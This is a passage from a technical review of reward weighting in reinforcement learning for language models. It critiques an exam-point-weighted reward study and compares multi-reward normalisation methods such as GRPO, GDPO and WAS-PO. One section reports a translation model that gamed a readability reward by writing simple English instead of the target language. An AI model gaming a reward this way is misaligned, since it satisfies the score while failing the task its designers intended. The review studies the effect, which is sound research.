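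The study appeared in October 2025. Yu's website still listed it as a preprint in July 2026, and there appears to be no revised version, public review, training code or replication. The questions and their values are public, so other researchers could repeat the experiment.

### Questions and rewards

The questions come from exams in many subjects, mostly in Chinese, with reference answers by subject experts. Yu and colleagues used 100,000 questions for training and 8,000 for testing, and no exam contributed to both sets. A question's value, v, is its points divided by the total points of its exam. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

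s = 1 + min(10v, 1).

On a 100-point exam, a correct answer to a 2-point question therefore earns a reward of 1.2, and a correct answer to a 10-point question earns 2, the maximum. The average v was 0.02, so the average reward for a correct answer was about 1.2. Only 1.18% of the training questions had a v above 0.1, where the cap takes effect.

Dividing by the exam's total points makes a question's value depend on the exam's length, so questions on a short exam can earn more without being more important. If all questions on an exam carry equal points, each question on a ten-question quiz has a v of 0.1 and earns a reward of 2, while each question on a 100-question final has a v of 0.01 and earns 1.1.

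The experiment trained the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with REINFORCE++, RLOO and GRPO. Each model went through the training questions once and could write up to 1,024 tokens per answer. In testing, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the final part of each answer with the reference answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a related paper from the same team, reports that this grader agreed with people on 92.9% of 500 college exam answers. Grading errors would favor the weighted models only if the grader erred in their favor more often than it did for the other models.

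### Accuracy and length

The first number in each table cell comes from the model trained with equal rewards, and the second comes from the model trained with weighted rewards.

| Algorithm and model size | Plain accuracy | Value-weighted accuracy | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 63.8 → 65.3 | 55.0 → 57.0 | 168.1 → 84.8 |
| RLOO, 7B | 65.9 → 66.6 | 56.7 → 58.9 | 186.2 → 86.4 |
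| GRPO, 7B | 65.7 → 66.2 | 56.0 → 57.7 | 251.1 → 100.4 |
| Average, 7B | 65.1 → 66.0 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 201.8 → 90.5 |
| REINFORCE++, 32B | 67.7 → 71.0 | 57.6 → 61.9 | 226.2 → 68.7 |
| RLOO, 32B | 70.9 → 72.3 | 60.9 → 63.3 | 345.5 → 78.7 |
| GRPO, 32B | 70.6 → 71.3 | 59.9 → 61.7 | 169.0 → 148.3 |
| Average, 32B | 69.7 → 71.5 | 59.5 → 62.3 | 246.9 → 98.6 |

Across the six pairs, value-weighted accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points and plain accuracy by about 1.4. More than half of the gain is therefore a general improvement, and only about one point comes from a shift toward valuable questions.

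Yu and colleagues also report "value density", which is value-weighted accuracy divided by average answer length. It more than doubled at both model sizes, almost entirely because the answers got shorter. For the 32B models, value-weighted accuracy rose by 5% in relative terms while length fell by 60%.

The weighted models also did as well or better on most of the general tests that Yu and colleagues tried. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the weighted 32B model scored 43.4% and the unweighted model 39.9%, a difference of only seven questions. On SuperGPQA, a much broader test, the scores were 36.2% and 34.0%. The two models tied on MMLU-Pro and were half a point apart on a Chinese test. The 7B models differed by one point at most. These tests don't weight questions by importance, so better scores on them are not evidence that a model has learned to prioritize important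 questions.

### Gains on high-value and low-value questions

A better test of that is whether accuracy rose more on the most valuable fifth of the test questions than on the least valuable fifth. The last column of the table gives the gain on high-value questions minus the gain on low-value questions, in percentage points.

| Algorithm and model size | High-value questions | Low-value questions | Difference in gains |
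| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 54.5 → 58.0 | 68.9 → 69.8 | 2.6 |
| RLOO, 7B | 57.4 → 58.8 | 71.6 → 71.8 | 1.2 |
| GRPO, 7B | 55.7 → 57.1 | 71.9 → 72.4 | 0.9 |
| REINFORCE++, 32B | 57.6 → 62.9 | 73.4 → 76.2 | 2.5 |
| RLOO, 32B | 60.9 → 62.1 | 76.6 → 78.1 | −0.3 |
| GRPO, 32B | 59.3 → 61.0 | 76.8 → 76.6 | 1.9 |

The difference averages about 1.5 points and is negative once. Each fifth contains 1,600 questions. If one model in a pair were right and the other wrong on 15% of them, the difference in gains would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. So no single row is convincing, but five positive results out of six are some evidence of a real shift.

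The high-value questions are also much harder. With equal rewards, the 7B RLOO model answered 57.4% of them correctly, compared with 71.6% of the low-value ones. Harder questions leave more room for improvement, but that explains only a little of the shift. A given increase in log-odds raises a pass rate p in proportion to p(1 − p), which across the six unweighted models is about 1.24 times as large for the high-value questions. The average gain on low-value questions was about 1 point, so the same increase in log-odds would have produced a gain of about 1.2 points on high-value questions, but the actual gain was 2.4. Harder questions may still respond differently to training for other reasons, such as needing longer answers, so the result does not establish that importance caused the larger gain.

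Accuracy on the low-value questions rose in five of the six pairs, which is surprising. Their rewards were below the average of 1.2, and the Adam optimizer largely cancels a factor that all rewards share, so these questions should have had a slightly smaller share of each update than under equal rewards. The model should therefore have learned them a little more slowly. Practice on high-value questions might have helped with the low-value ones, but something besides the weights might also have improved the weighted models.

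### The control runs

To isolate the effect of the real values, Yu and colleagues trained more 7B models with RLOO. One control gave every correct answer a reward of 1.2, and another shuffled the values among the training questions. They also varied the constant that multiplies v and removed the cap in one run. The average rewards in the table are estimated from the average v, and the cap lowers them slightly for the larger constants.

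| Reward for a correct answer | Average reward | Plain accuracy | Value-weighted accuracy | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal, 1 | 1.00 | 65.9 | 56.7 | 186.2 |
| Equal, 1.2 | 1.20 | 65.3 | 55.1 | 358.4 |
| Shuffled values | 1.2 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 280.5 |
| Real values, constant 1 | 1.02 | 66.4 | 58.1 | 101.5 |
| Real values, constant 5 | 1.1 | 66.1 | 56.8 | 141.0 |
| Real values, constant 10 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 58.9 | 86.4 |
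| Real values, constant 15 | 1.3 | 66.3 | 58.1 | 62.4 |
| Real values, constant 20 | 1.4 | 66.1 | 56.8 | 157.9 |
| Real values, no cap | 1.2 | 66.4 | 57.6 | 201.6 |

Raising every reward to 1.2 should do very little, because Adam cancels most of a common factor. Yet this run scored 1.6 points lower than the baseline on value-weighted accuracy, and its answers were almost twice as long. Chance variation between two nearly identical training runs is a more likely explanation than the one Yu and colleagues give, which is that uniform scaling harms performance.

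The causal claim depends mainly on the comparison with shuffled values. The model trained on the real values scored 1.5 points higher on value-weighted accuracy than the model trained on shuffled values, and 0.2 points higher on plain accuracy. We would expect this pattern if the weights directed learning toward valuable questions. But the 1.5-point gap is no larger than the 1.6-point gap between the two runs with equal rewards. Yu and colleagues also shuffled the values across the whole training set, which removed their relation to difficulty as well as to importance. Shuffling only among equally difficult questions would have separated the effect of importance from that of difficulty.

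The results for different constants don't follow a clear pattern. Constants of 5 and 20 gave a value-weighted accuracy of 56.8, almost the same as the baseline's 56.7, while 1, 10 and 15 gave 58.1 or more. If the weights produced the gain, a constant of 5 should have worked better than a constant of 1. With a constant of 1, the rewards are almost equal: a question worth 1% of its exam has a reward of 1.01, and one worth 4% has a reward of 1.04. Yet this run produced about two thirds of the gain in value-weighted accuracy and 85% of the reduction in length seen with a constant of 10.

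Assuming the constant was still 10, removing the cap changed the reward for only about one in 85 training questions. The answers, however, were more than twice as long as with the cap. Yu and colleagues suggest that very large rewards made training unstable. This is possible, since a question worth half of its exam would earn 6 instead of 2, but it doesn't explain why the almost equal rewards succeeded.

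Yu and colleagues also chose the constant of 10 because it gave the best balance of accuracy and length in these runs, and they do not mention using a separate set of questions to choose it. Value-weighted accuracy averaged 57.7 across the five constants, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If the constant made no difference and the results varied by that much at random, the best of five would still exceed their average by about 1.1 points. The 2.2-point gain for the 7B RLOO pair is therefore probably too high. The other five pairs avoid this problem if the constant was chosen from the 7B RLOO runs alone.

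### Which version of GRPO?

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which cancels a per-prompt weight. The weighted and unweighted GRPO runs should therefore have differed by little more than chance. Yet value-weighted accuracy rose by 1.7 points for the 7B model and 1.8 for the 32B model, and the 7B model's answers became 60% shorter. Either Yu and colleagues used a version of GRPO that preserves the weight, or two runs of the same training can differ by this much.

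The published details do not settle the question. Yu and colleagues cite *DeepSeekMath* for GRPO and mention no change to the division, but they don't name their software or say how many responses they sampled per prompt. The best clues come from Su and colleagues, who used the same 7B model, learning rate, batch size, token limit and single pass through the data. They kept most of the default settings of OpenRLHF, an open-source training program, and sampled four responses per prompt for most algorithms but eight for GRPO, which was unstable with four. They too describe GRPO only by citing its original paper. Yu and colleagues therefore most likely used the standard version, though this is an inference.

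An earlier version of the related paper, by Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), describes another step that could have affected all three algorithms. They standardized the rewards within each batch, then subtracted the penalty for drift. If a batch contained many prompts, standardization would preserve the ratios between importance weights but cancel any factor common to all of them. Training with a reward of 1.2 would then have repeated the baseline with different random samples, and the differences of 1.6 points in value-weighted accuracy and 172 tokens in length would be entirely due to chance.

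If "batch" instead meant the responses to a single prompt, standardizing the rewards would have canceled the importance weights under every algorithm. This reading fits how Su and colleagues handled batches in which all rewards were equal. They set the standardized rewards to zero and explained that such samples were too easy or too difficult for the model. Equal rewards would be common among four responses to one question but very rare across a batch of 128 different questions. However, the 2026 version reports no clear benefit from standardizing the batch, so the team may have dropped this step before the experiment with exam points.

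### Variation between runs

Yu and colleagues report one result per setting and don't mention repeated runs or random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. In other studies, repeated runs differ by about as much as the gains Yu and colleagues report. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two runs that differed only in their seeds were up to 2.1 points apart on most tests and 4.0 points apart on GPQA. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the scores of three nearly identical RLOO runs spanned 1.6 points on tasks similar to the training data and 2.0 points on other tasks, although much of the variation on individual tests came from the small number of test questions.

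Variation between runs can also be large enough to reverse a conclusion about a reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models three times with each of two rewards and measured how much their behavior depended on a particular factor. With one of the rewards, the effects were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so a single run could have shown an effect in either direction.

The number of runs needed to detect an effect depends on this variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

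16 × (σ / δ)²

runs with each reward, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ were 5 points, detecting a 2-point gain would take 100 runs with each reward. The two runs with equal rewards in the exam experiment suggest a σ of about 1.1 points, although two runs give a very rough estimate. At that level, five runs with each reward would be enough.

The six pairs partly make up for the lack of repeats. If weighting had no effect and each pair were equally likely to favor either model, all six would favor the weighted one only 1 time in 64. The gains also range from 1.7 to 4.3 points, so the average does not depend on one pair. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the overall gain. The evidence is weaker if GRPO canceled the weights. The two GRPO pairs would then provide no evidence about weighting, and the other four would all favor the weighted model by chance 1 time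 in 16. The GRPO gains would also show that a difference of nearly 2 points can arise without any effect of the weights.

### Using difficulty in place of value

Most training questions don't come with exam points, so Yu and colleagues also tested two substitutes on WebInstruct-verified, a set of English questions on general subjects. They trained on 10,000 questions, 2,000 from each of five levels between primary school and PhD. The first substitute assigned 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points out of 100 to the five levels, so the reward for a correct answer rose from 1.1 to 1.8. The second used a 7B model to predict each question's points. On exam questions, the model's predictions matched the real points exactly 79.5% of the time and had a correlation of 0.91 with them.

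The table gives plain accuracy followed by value-weighted accuracy.

| Algorithm | Equal rewards | Values from difficulty | Predicted values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE++ | 19.1 / 16.9 | 21.2 / 19.3 | 21.6 / 19.6 |
| RLOO | 20.0 / 18.0 | 20.3 / 18.4 | 21.3 / 19.1 |
| GRPO | 19.4 / 17.0 | 20.6 / 18.7 | 20.3 / 18.2 |

Both substitutes did better than equal rewards under every algorithm. Values based on difficulty raised value-weighted accuracy by 1.5 points on average and plain accuracy by 1.2. Predicted values raised the same two measures by 1.7 and 1.6. Plain accuracy rose almost as much as value-weighted accuracy, so there is little sign that the models shifted toward valuable questions.

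These results are also less certain than those on the exam questions. The test had 1,000 questions, so a gain of 1.5 points is about 15 more correct answers. Training with equal rewards barely improved on the untrained model, which had a plain accuracy of 18.8% and a value-weighted accuracy of 17.0%. Correct answers to PhD questions earned the largest difficulty-based reward, but the test contained only ten of these questions, and no model answered more than one correctly.

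Yu and colleagues describe the difficulty labels as noisy human values, but an experiment with such labels can't separate difficulty from importance. It tests whether larger rewards for harder questions help, as Heckel and colleagues did by giving hard prompts more weight.

### Why the answers became shorter

Yu and colleagues explain the shorter answers by analyzing the special token that ends a response. Let πₑ be the probability that the model stops at a given point. Let pₑ be the chance that its answer is correct if it stops there, and p_c the average chance if it continues. The gradient for any token's logit is the token's probability times the difference between the expected reward after choosing it and the expected reward overall. The expected reward after stopping is s pₑ, and overall it is

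s[πₑ pₑ + (1 − πₑ)p_c].

Subtracting the second from the first gives s(1 − πₑ)(pₑ − p_c), so the gradient for stopping is

s πₑ(1 − πₑ)(pₑ − p_c).

Training makes the model more likely to choose whichever option, stopping or continuing, gives the better chance of a correct answer. The weight s strengthens this effect. According to Yu and colleagues, this teaches the model to stop early on simple, low-value questions and to keep working on complex, high-value ones.

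They support this account with four plots of the probability of stopping. Compared with the unweighted model, the weighted one became likely to stop much earlier on the low-value prompts and was less likely to stop on the high-value prompts.

The lengths across all the exam runs are stronger evidence that something about the weighted runs shortened the answers. The ten runs that used the real values with the cap, six from the pairs and four with other constants, averaged between 62 and 158 tokens. The eight runs without the real values, including the shuffled and uniform controls, averaged between 168 and 358. If the two kinds of run did not really differ, every run of the first kind would be shorter than every run of the second only about once in 44,000 times. The one uncapped run with the real values averaged 201.6 tokens, which is within the range of the runs without them.

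The derivation doesn't explain this difference well. The weight is always positive, so it cannot change whether training favors stopping or continuing. It is also close to 1 on low-value prompts. If πₑ is 0.1 and stopping raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 80%, the gradient for stopping is 0.0090 with equal rewards, 0.0099 with a weight of 1.1 and 0.0180 with a weight of 2. The weight should therefore affect high-value prompts most and low-value prompts only slightly, but the plots show marked shortening on low-value prompts.

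Because all prompts share the same parameters, a habit the model learns on high-value prompts could spread to low-value ones. The plots suggest that brevity did not spread this way, because they show the model becoming less likely to stop on high-value prompts. If larger rewards for brief, correct answers to those prompts had made the model brief everywhere, its answers to them would have become shorter too. Separate average lengths for high-value and low-value questions would show how typical the four plots are, but Yu and colleagues do not report them.

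The control runs also count against the explanation. If a uniform reward of 1.2 had any effect, it should have strengthened the same tendency to stop, but the answers became longer. The answers became much shorter with the real values and a constant of 1, even though this setting barely changed the gradient. An unreported difference in setup between the runs with and without the real values could produce this pattern, although nothing in the paper indicates one.

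Length may also vary easily because the reward does little to control it. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 60 tokens or 350. Across the nine 7B RLOO runs, average length varied almost sixfold while plain accuracy stayed between 65.3% and 66.6%. Small random differences early in training could therefore grow into large differences in length. This would explain the variation among the control runs, but not why nearly all the runs with real values gave shorter answers.

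Shorter answers might in turn have contributed to the gains in accuracy. Across the same nine runs, the correlation between average length and value-weighted accuracy was −0.78, or −0.53 without the uniform control. One possible reason is the 1,024-token limit, since the grader would mark an answer wrong if the model reached the limit before finishing. Hard questions probably need longer answers, and the high-value questions were harder, so writing more concisely could have helped most on those even if the model had learned nothing about their importance. This would matter even if only one or two answers in a hundred reached the limit. Counting the cut-off answers in each run would show whether they account for any of the gain.

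## Weights on several rewards for the same response

Yu and colleagues' reward did not favor short answers. A designer who wants short answers can add a second reward based on length. Each response's total then combines two scores, so the formula for effective weights on a test also applies to the responses sampled for one prompt.

### Adding the rewards before normalizing

When a response has several rewards, GRPO usually takes their weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ, and then standardizes the total. Below, σ is the standard deviation of the total within the group, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of reward j within the group.

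Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a length score that favors shorter answers has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two are uncorrelated and have equal weights, correctness contributes 25 times as much variance as length (0.25 compared with 0.01), or 96% of the total. If longer answers are more often correct and the correlation is −0.5, the effective weight of length is −7%, so responses with better length scores get lower advantages on average.

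*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same imbalance as the correlation between each reward and the advantage. When the rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, this correlation is σⱼ / σ for reward j. In this example, it is 0.98 for correctness and 0.20 for length.

If all eight responses are correct, correctness contributes nothing to the advantage, whatever its weight. The standard deviation of the rewards then comes only from the length scores and might be only 0.01. Because GRPO divides by this standard deviation, an extra 0.01 on the length score raises the advantage by 1, compared with 0.02 in the group with four correct answers.

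Ichihara and colleagues found an imbalance between rewards when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easy Japanese. One reward measured the translation's accuracy and the other its readability, and the readability reward varied more. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to write simple English, which the readability formula scored highly because it contained no difficult Japanese words. In a similar experiment with Chinese, the share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. Removing the division by σ, as Dr. GRPO does, did not help because it does not change the ratio between the rewards' variances.

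### Normalizing each reward before adding

The simplest remedy is to standardize each reward within the group and then add:

A = w₁(r₁ − mean₁)/σ₁ + … + wₖ(rₖ − meanₖ)/σₖ.

MO-GRPO does this with equal weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum but allows unequal weights, then standardizes the result over the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't enlarge the updates. In the example, correctness and length now contribute equally to the variance.

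In the Chinese experiment, MO-GRPO reduced the share of outputs that were not in Chinese to 5.6%. Much of the problem came from a readability score that rewarded English. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for such outputs, the share fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. A judge model then preferred the GRPO translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, and the MO-GRPO translations 74.0% of the time.

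Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model writes structured requests to other software. One reward checked the request's format and the other checked its content. Over five runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The model never learned the format when it was trained without any division by the standard deviation.

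Other researchers' comparisons favor GDPO less. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained programming models of four sizes. Average accuracy under GDPO and GRPO differed by less than 0.2 percentage points for the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GDPO on mathematics with a length limit. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO kept to the limit 97.8% of the time but answered only 13.4% of questions correctly, compared with 25.8% before training and 39.0% after training on the ordinary sum of the rewards. Standardizing each reward separately but omitting GDPO's final batch step gave 38.8%, so separate standardization alone does not explain GDPO's low accuracy.

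### What standardizing restores

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), under GDPO each reward contributes in proportion to its weight. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, similarly write that GDPO realigns the direction of optimization with the designer's preferences. Whether it does depends on what the designer meant by the weights.

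A weight can set how much a point of one reward counts relative to a point of another. Equal weights then mean that a full point of correctness counts exactly as much as a full point of length score. Adding the raw rewards already does this. GRPO divides both rewards by the same σ, so their coefficients in the gradient stay equal on every prompt. Length has less influence because the responses differ less in length score, which leaves less reward to gain or lose.

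A weight can also be a share of influence, and standardizing does give equally weighted, uncorrelated rewards equal shares of the variance. But it changes the prices. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that, apart from a factor common to the batch, GDPO's coefficient on the gradient of raw reward j for prompt x is

wⱼ / σⱼ(x).

In the example, the coefficients are 2 for correctness and 10 for length, so one point of length score counts as much as five points of correctness. This ratio will be different on another prompt. If all the answers are correct and the length scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, the coefficient on length is 100. GDPO therefore enlarges tiny differences in length score when all the answers are correct, as GRPO does. Unlike GRPO, it also enlarges them when correctness varies.

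The division also magnifies noise, as it does with a single reward. In RAGEN-2, Wang and colleagues prove that, with this division, the squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward's variance. If the reward's standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the noise stays the same, the bound becomes 25 times as large.

A fixed scale avoids most of these changes. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from older translation data, and used the same values for every prompt. This also prevented the model from sacrificing accuracy for readability, and the results were only slightly worse than when they standardized within each group. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than standardizing within each group, but warn that the right scale differs between kinds of text.

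### Changing the weight on length

Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights changes a model's behavior. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and set the weight on length to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the rate changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The rate rose clearly only when the length weight was lowered to 0.25.

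Standardization can produce such a threshold. Liu and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question. Suppose eight are correct, and one of those eight is the only response that is too long. Correct responses have a standardized correctness score of 1 and wrong ones −1. The length reward's standard deviation is only 0.24 because 15 of the 16 responses earn it, so the long response has a standardized length score of −3.87. The table gives GDPO's advantages before the batch step, which doesn't change their signs. In the last two columns, a response earns the length reward only if it is also correct.

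| Weight on length | Correct but too long | Wrong but short enough | Correct but too long, conditional reward | Wrong but short enough, conditional reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2.87 | −0.74 | 0.12 | −1.88 |
| 0.75 | −1.90 | −0.81 | 0.34 | −1.66 |
| 0.5 | −0.94 | −0.87 | 0.56 | −1.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.94 | 0.78 | −1.22 |

With the ordinary length reward, GDPO discourages a correct but long answer more than a wrong but short one at every weight except 0.25. Adding the raw rewards would produce a tie at a weight of 1 and favor the correct answer at any lower weight. GDPO's ranking of the two answers can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO adds the raw rewards and its rate on AIME also rose clearly only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues argue that brevity is easier to learn than solving hard problems, so a model learns it much sooner, and moderate changes in the weight don't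 stop the model from satisfying the length limit first.

Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better than lowering its weight. Under GDPO, the condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the condition in place, lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily loosened the constraint on length, as a designer would expect. The condition works like a conjunctive standard on an exam, since brevity can no longer make up for a wrong answer.

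### Removing correlations

Standardizing doesn't prevent two correlated rewards from counting the same quality twice. Whitening is a transformation that turns correlated scores into uncorrelated ones with a variance of 1. Let Z be the list of standardized rewards for a response, w the list of weights and Σ the matrix of correlations between the rewards. The whitened total is

A = wᵀ Σ^(−1/2) Z.

For two rewards with weights a and b and a correlation of ρ, this becomes

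A = (a + b)(Z₁ + Z₂) / (2√(1 + ρ)) + (a − b)(Z₁ − Z₂) / (2√(1 − ρ)).

When the rewards are positively correlated, whitening shrinks the sum Z₁ + Z₂, which represents what they share, and enlarges the difference Z₁ − Z₂, which represents how they differ.

Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, use whitening in reward-decorrelated policy optimization, or RDPO. They first replace ordinary standardization with a method less sensitive to outliers. This method sorts a group's scores, compresses large gaps between neighbors with a logarithm, divides each gap by the sum of all the gaps, and maps the resulting positions onto a bell curve. They then whiten the rewards and add them with equal weights.

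In the two-reward formula, equal weights make the second term zero, so whitening only divides Z₁ + Z₂ by √(1 + ρ). If the two rewards have the same variance, this can make the whole task count for more or less in the batch but cannot change the balance between them. Three of the four tasks in Bai and colleagues' training had exactly two rewards. The bell-curve step also does not fix the problem of tiny differences, because dividing by the sum of the gaps spreads even nearly equal scores over the full range.

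RDPO nevertheless did better than GDPO on several tests of a smaller model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, RDPO scored 83.6 and GDPO 78.6. The bell-curve step alone scored 81.7, and whitening alone scored 81.3. On creative writing, however, RDPO scored 21.5, below GDPO's 24.0 and the starting model's 30.1. On the much larger LongCat-Flash, RDPO scored 76.1% on hard general requests and GRPO 65.8%, but the results in mathematics and programming were mixed. Bai and colleagues did not report a GDPO run at that size.

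Olaleye and colleagues' WAS-PO applies whitening with unequal weights, and standardizes over the batch rather than the group. The second term of the formula then matters. As ρ approaches 1, the divisor √(1 − ρ) approaches zero and the difference between the rewards dominates. The coefficient on the reward with the smaller weight, b, becomes negative when

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

Decorrelating two rewards before weighting them can make the coefficient on one of them negative. Suppose two standardized rewards are decorrelated using the inverse square root of their correlation matrix, then given weights of 1 and 0.3. The coefficient on the second reward is negative when the correlation is above 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the coefficients on the standardized rewards are 2.94 and −2.01, so if two responses have the same first reward, training favors the one with the lower second reward.

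Olaleye and colleagues observed this on school mathematics. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and another 0.3 if it stated that answer in the required format. Nearly all correct answers were in that format at first, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. During training with whitening, accuracy rose from 68% to 81%, but the proportion of answers that earned the format reward fell from 67% to 13%. Whitening had reversed the format reward, which the designer wanted the model to earn, because the two rewards were so strongly correlated. Under GDPO, both proportions reached 86%.

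WAS-PO did better than GDPO on tool calling, where the rewards for accuracy, format and length had weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.3. The weighted sum of the raw rewards, averaged over training, was 1.130 with WAS-PO and 1.089 with GDPO, and it was higher with WAS-PO in all seven pairs of runs. But at the average correlations between the rewards, whitening changed the weights to 1.05, 0.30 and −0.15. Olaleye and colleagues therefore say that the intended weights do not explain the higher score. They suggest that whitening may have helped by shifting weight toward accuracy, since a response with an accuracy score of zero also earned nothing for format or length.

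Noise may also have driven part of GDPO's updates. When all four responses to a prompt earned some credit for accuracy, their format rewards were equal and their length scores lay between 0.61 and about 0.76. GDPO scaled these small differences up to the size of large ones, while WAS-PO divided them by the much larger spread across the batch. The experiments with three and four rewards do not separate the effect of whitening from that of batch standardization.

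The higher training score did not carry over to new prompts. With three rewards, accuracy was 0.438 for WAS-PO and 0.446 for GDPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With four rewards, WAS-PO scored about 0.03 lower than GDPO in the two runs with recorded scores.

### Adapting weights to variance

Jiang and colleagues, at Alibaba, designed DVAO to favor rewards that vary more within a group, on the grounds that they provide a stronger learning signal. They standardize each reward and then replace its weight with

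wⱼσⱼ / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₖσₖ).

Multiplying a standardized reward by σⱼ cancels the division by σⱼ, so the total is

A = (r − group mean of r) / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₖσₖ).

DVAO has the same numerator as GRPO, so it undoes the separate standardization and restores the original ratio between the rewards. Only its divisor differs. It is at least as large as GRPO's divisor, σ, and exceeds it most when the rewards conflict. In the running example, DVAO's advantages are 85% as large as GRPO's if correctness and length are uncorrelated, and 76% as large if their correlation is −0.5.

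On the mathematics tests where GDPO collapsed, DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy and kept to the length limit 99.9% of the time, compared with 39.0% and 96.4% for GRPO's ordinary sum. Jiang and colleagues credit the adaptive weights, but both methods weight the rewards in the same ratio on every prompt. Any real improvement must therefore come from how much weight each prompt gets.

Hu and colleagues' CorrGRPO also keeps the original numerator. It divides by the square root of the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix, leaving out rewards that don't vary within the group. This divisor doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. Average accuracy on four programming tests was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with GRPO, depending on model size.

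The table compares how much one more point of raw reward adds to the advantage when the correctness and length rewards have equal weights. In the mixed group, the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, the length reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. In the other group, every answer is correct and the length reward has a standard deviation of 0.01. The figures assume that the group's means and divisors are fixed, and they leave out GDPO's batch step.

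| Method | Correctness, mixed group | Length, mixed group | Length, all answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No division | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1.96 | 1.96 | 100 |
| GDPO | 2.00 | 10.00 | 100 |
| DVAO | 1.67 | 1.67 | 100 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

Among the methods with a group-based divisor, only CorrGRPO does not enlarge tiny length differences when every answer is correct. It does not change the 25 to 1 imbalance in variance, so a designer who wants length to have more influence still has to raise the weight on length.

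### Adapting weights to progress

Other methods change the weights as the model improves. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to compare two responses by writing out a discussion among several evaluators. The model earned rewards for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, efficiency and format. The format reward leveled off after about 50 training steps while the others were still improving.

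Qian and colleagues gave each reward a target score, Tⱼ. At each adjustment, the weight changes from wⱼ to

wⱼ × [1 + (1 − β) α (Tⱼ − average reward j)],

within fixed limits. The constant β makes the change gradual, and α is larger when the reward is below its target than when it is above. The weights then multiply GDPO's standardized rewards, so the coefficient on each raw reward is the current weight divided by σⱼ(x). On RewardBench, a test of judging ability, adaptive weights raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% under GDPO and from 87.5% to 90.0% under GRPO.

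These weights no longer express importance alone. A reward that stays below its target gains weight at every adjustment until it reaches the upper limit, whether the designer considers it very important or the target was too high. The targets and limits therefore do much of what the original weights did.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, keep the designer's weight as a separate factor. They multiply each standardized reward by

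wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)^γ,

where sⱼ is the reward's average in the batch as a fraction of its possible range, and γ controls how quickly the weight falls as the reward approaches its maximum. In the example with 16 responses, suppose half of all answers in the batch are correct, 99% are short enough, and γ is 1. Equal weights become 0.5 for correctness and 0.01 for length. The correct but long answer then has an advantage of 0.46 before the batch step, compared with −2.87 under GDPO.

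On mathematics, this method had higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per setting. It works well when the designer considers a nearly mastered goal good enough. For a safety requirement, the last 1% of failures may matter most, but the weight would shrink as the model approached the standard the designer wanted.

The order in which rewards level off also differs between tasks. In the tool-calling experiment of *SAW* (2026), correctness leveled off early and format kept changing, the reverse of what happened with JudgePanel. A fixed schedule that moves weight from format to correctness would have moved it the wrong way.

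All these methods also give every token in a response the same advantage, as *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out. If a response has a correct solution but a badly formatted last line, the weights determine whether training encourages or discourages the whole response, but they cannot make it encourage the solution and discourage the last line.

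## Importance weights on rubric criteria

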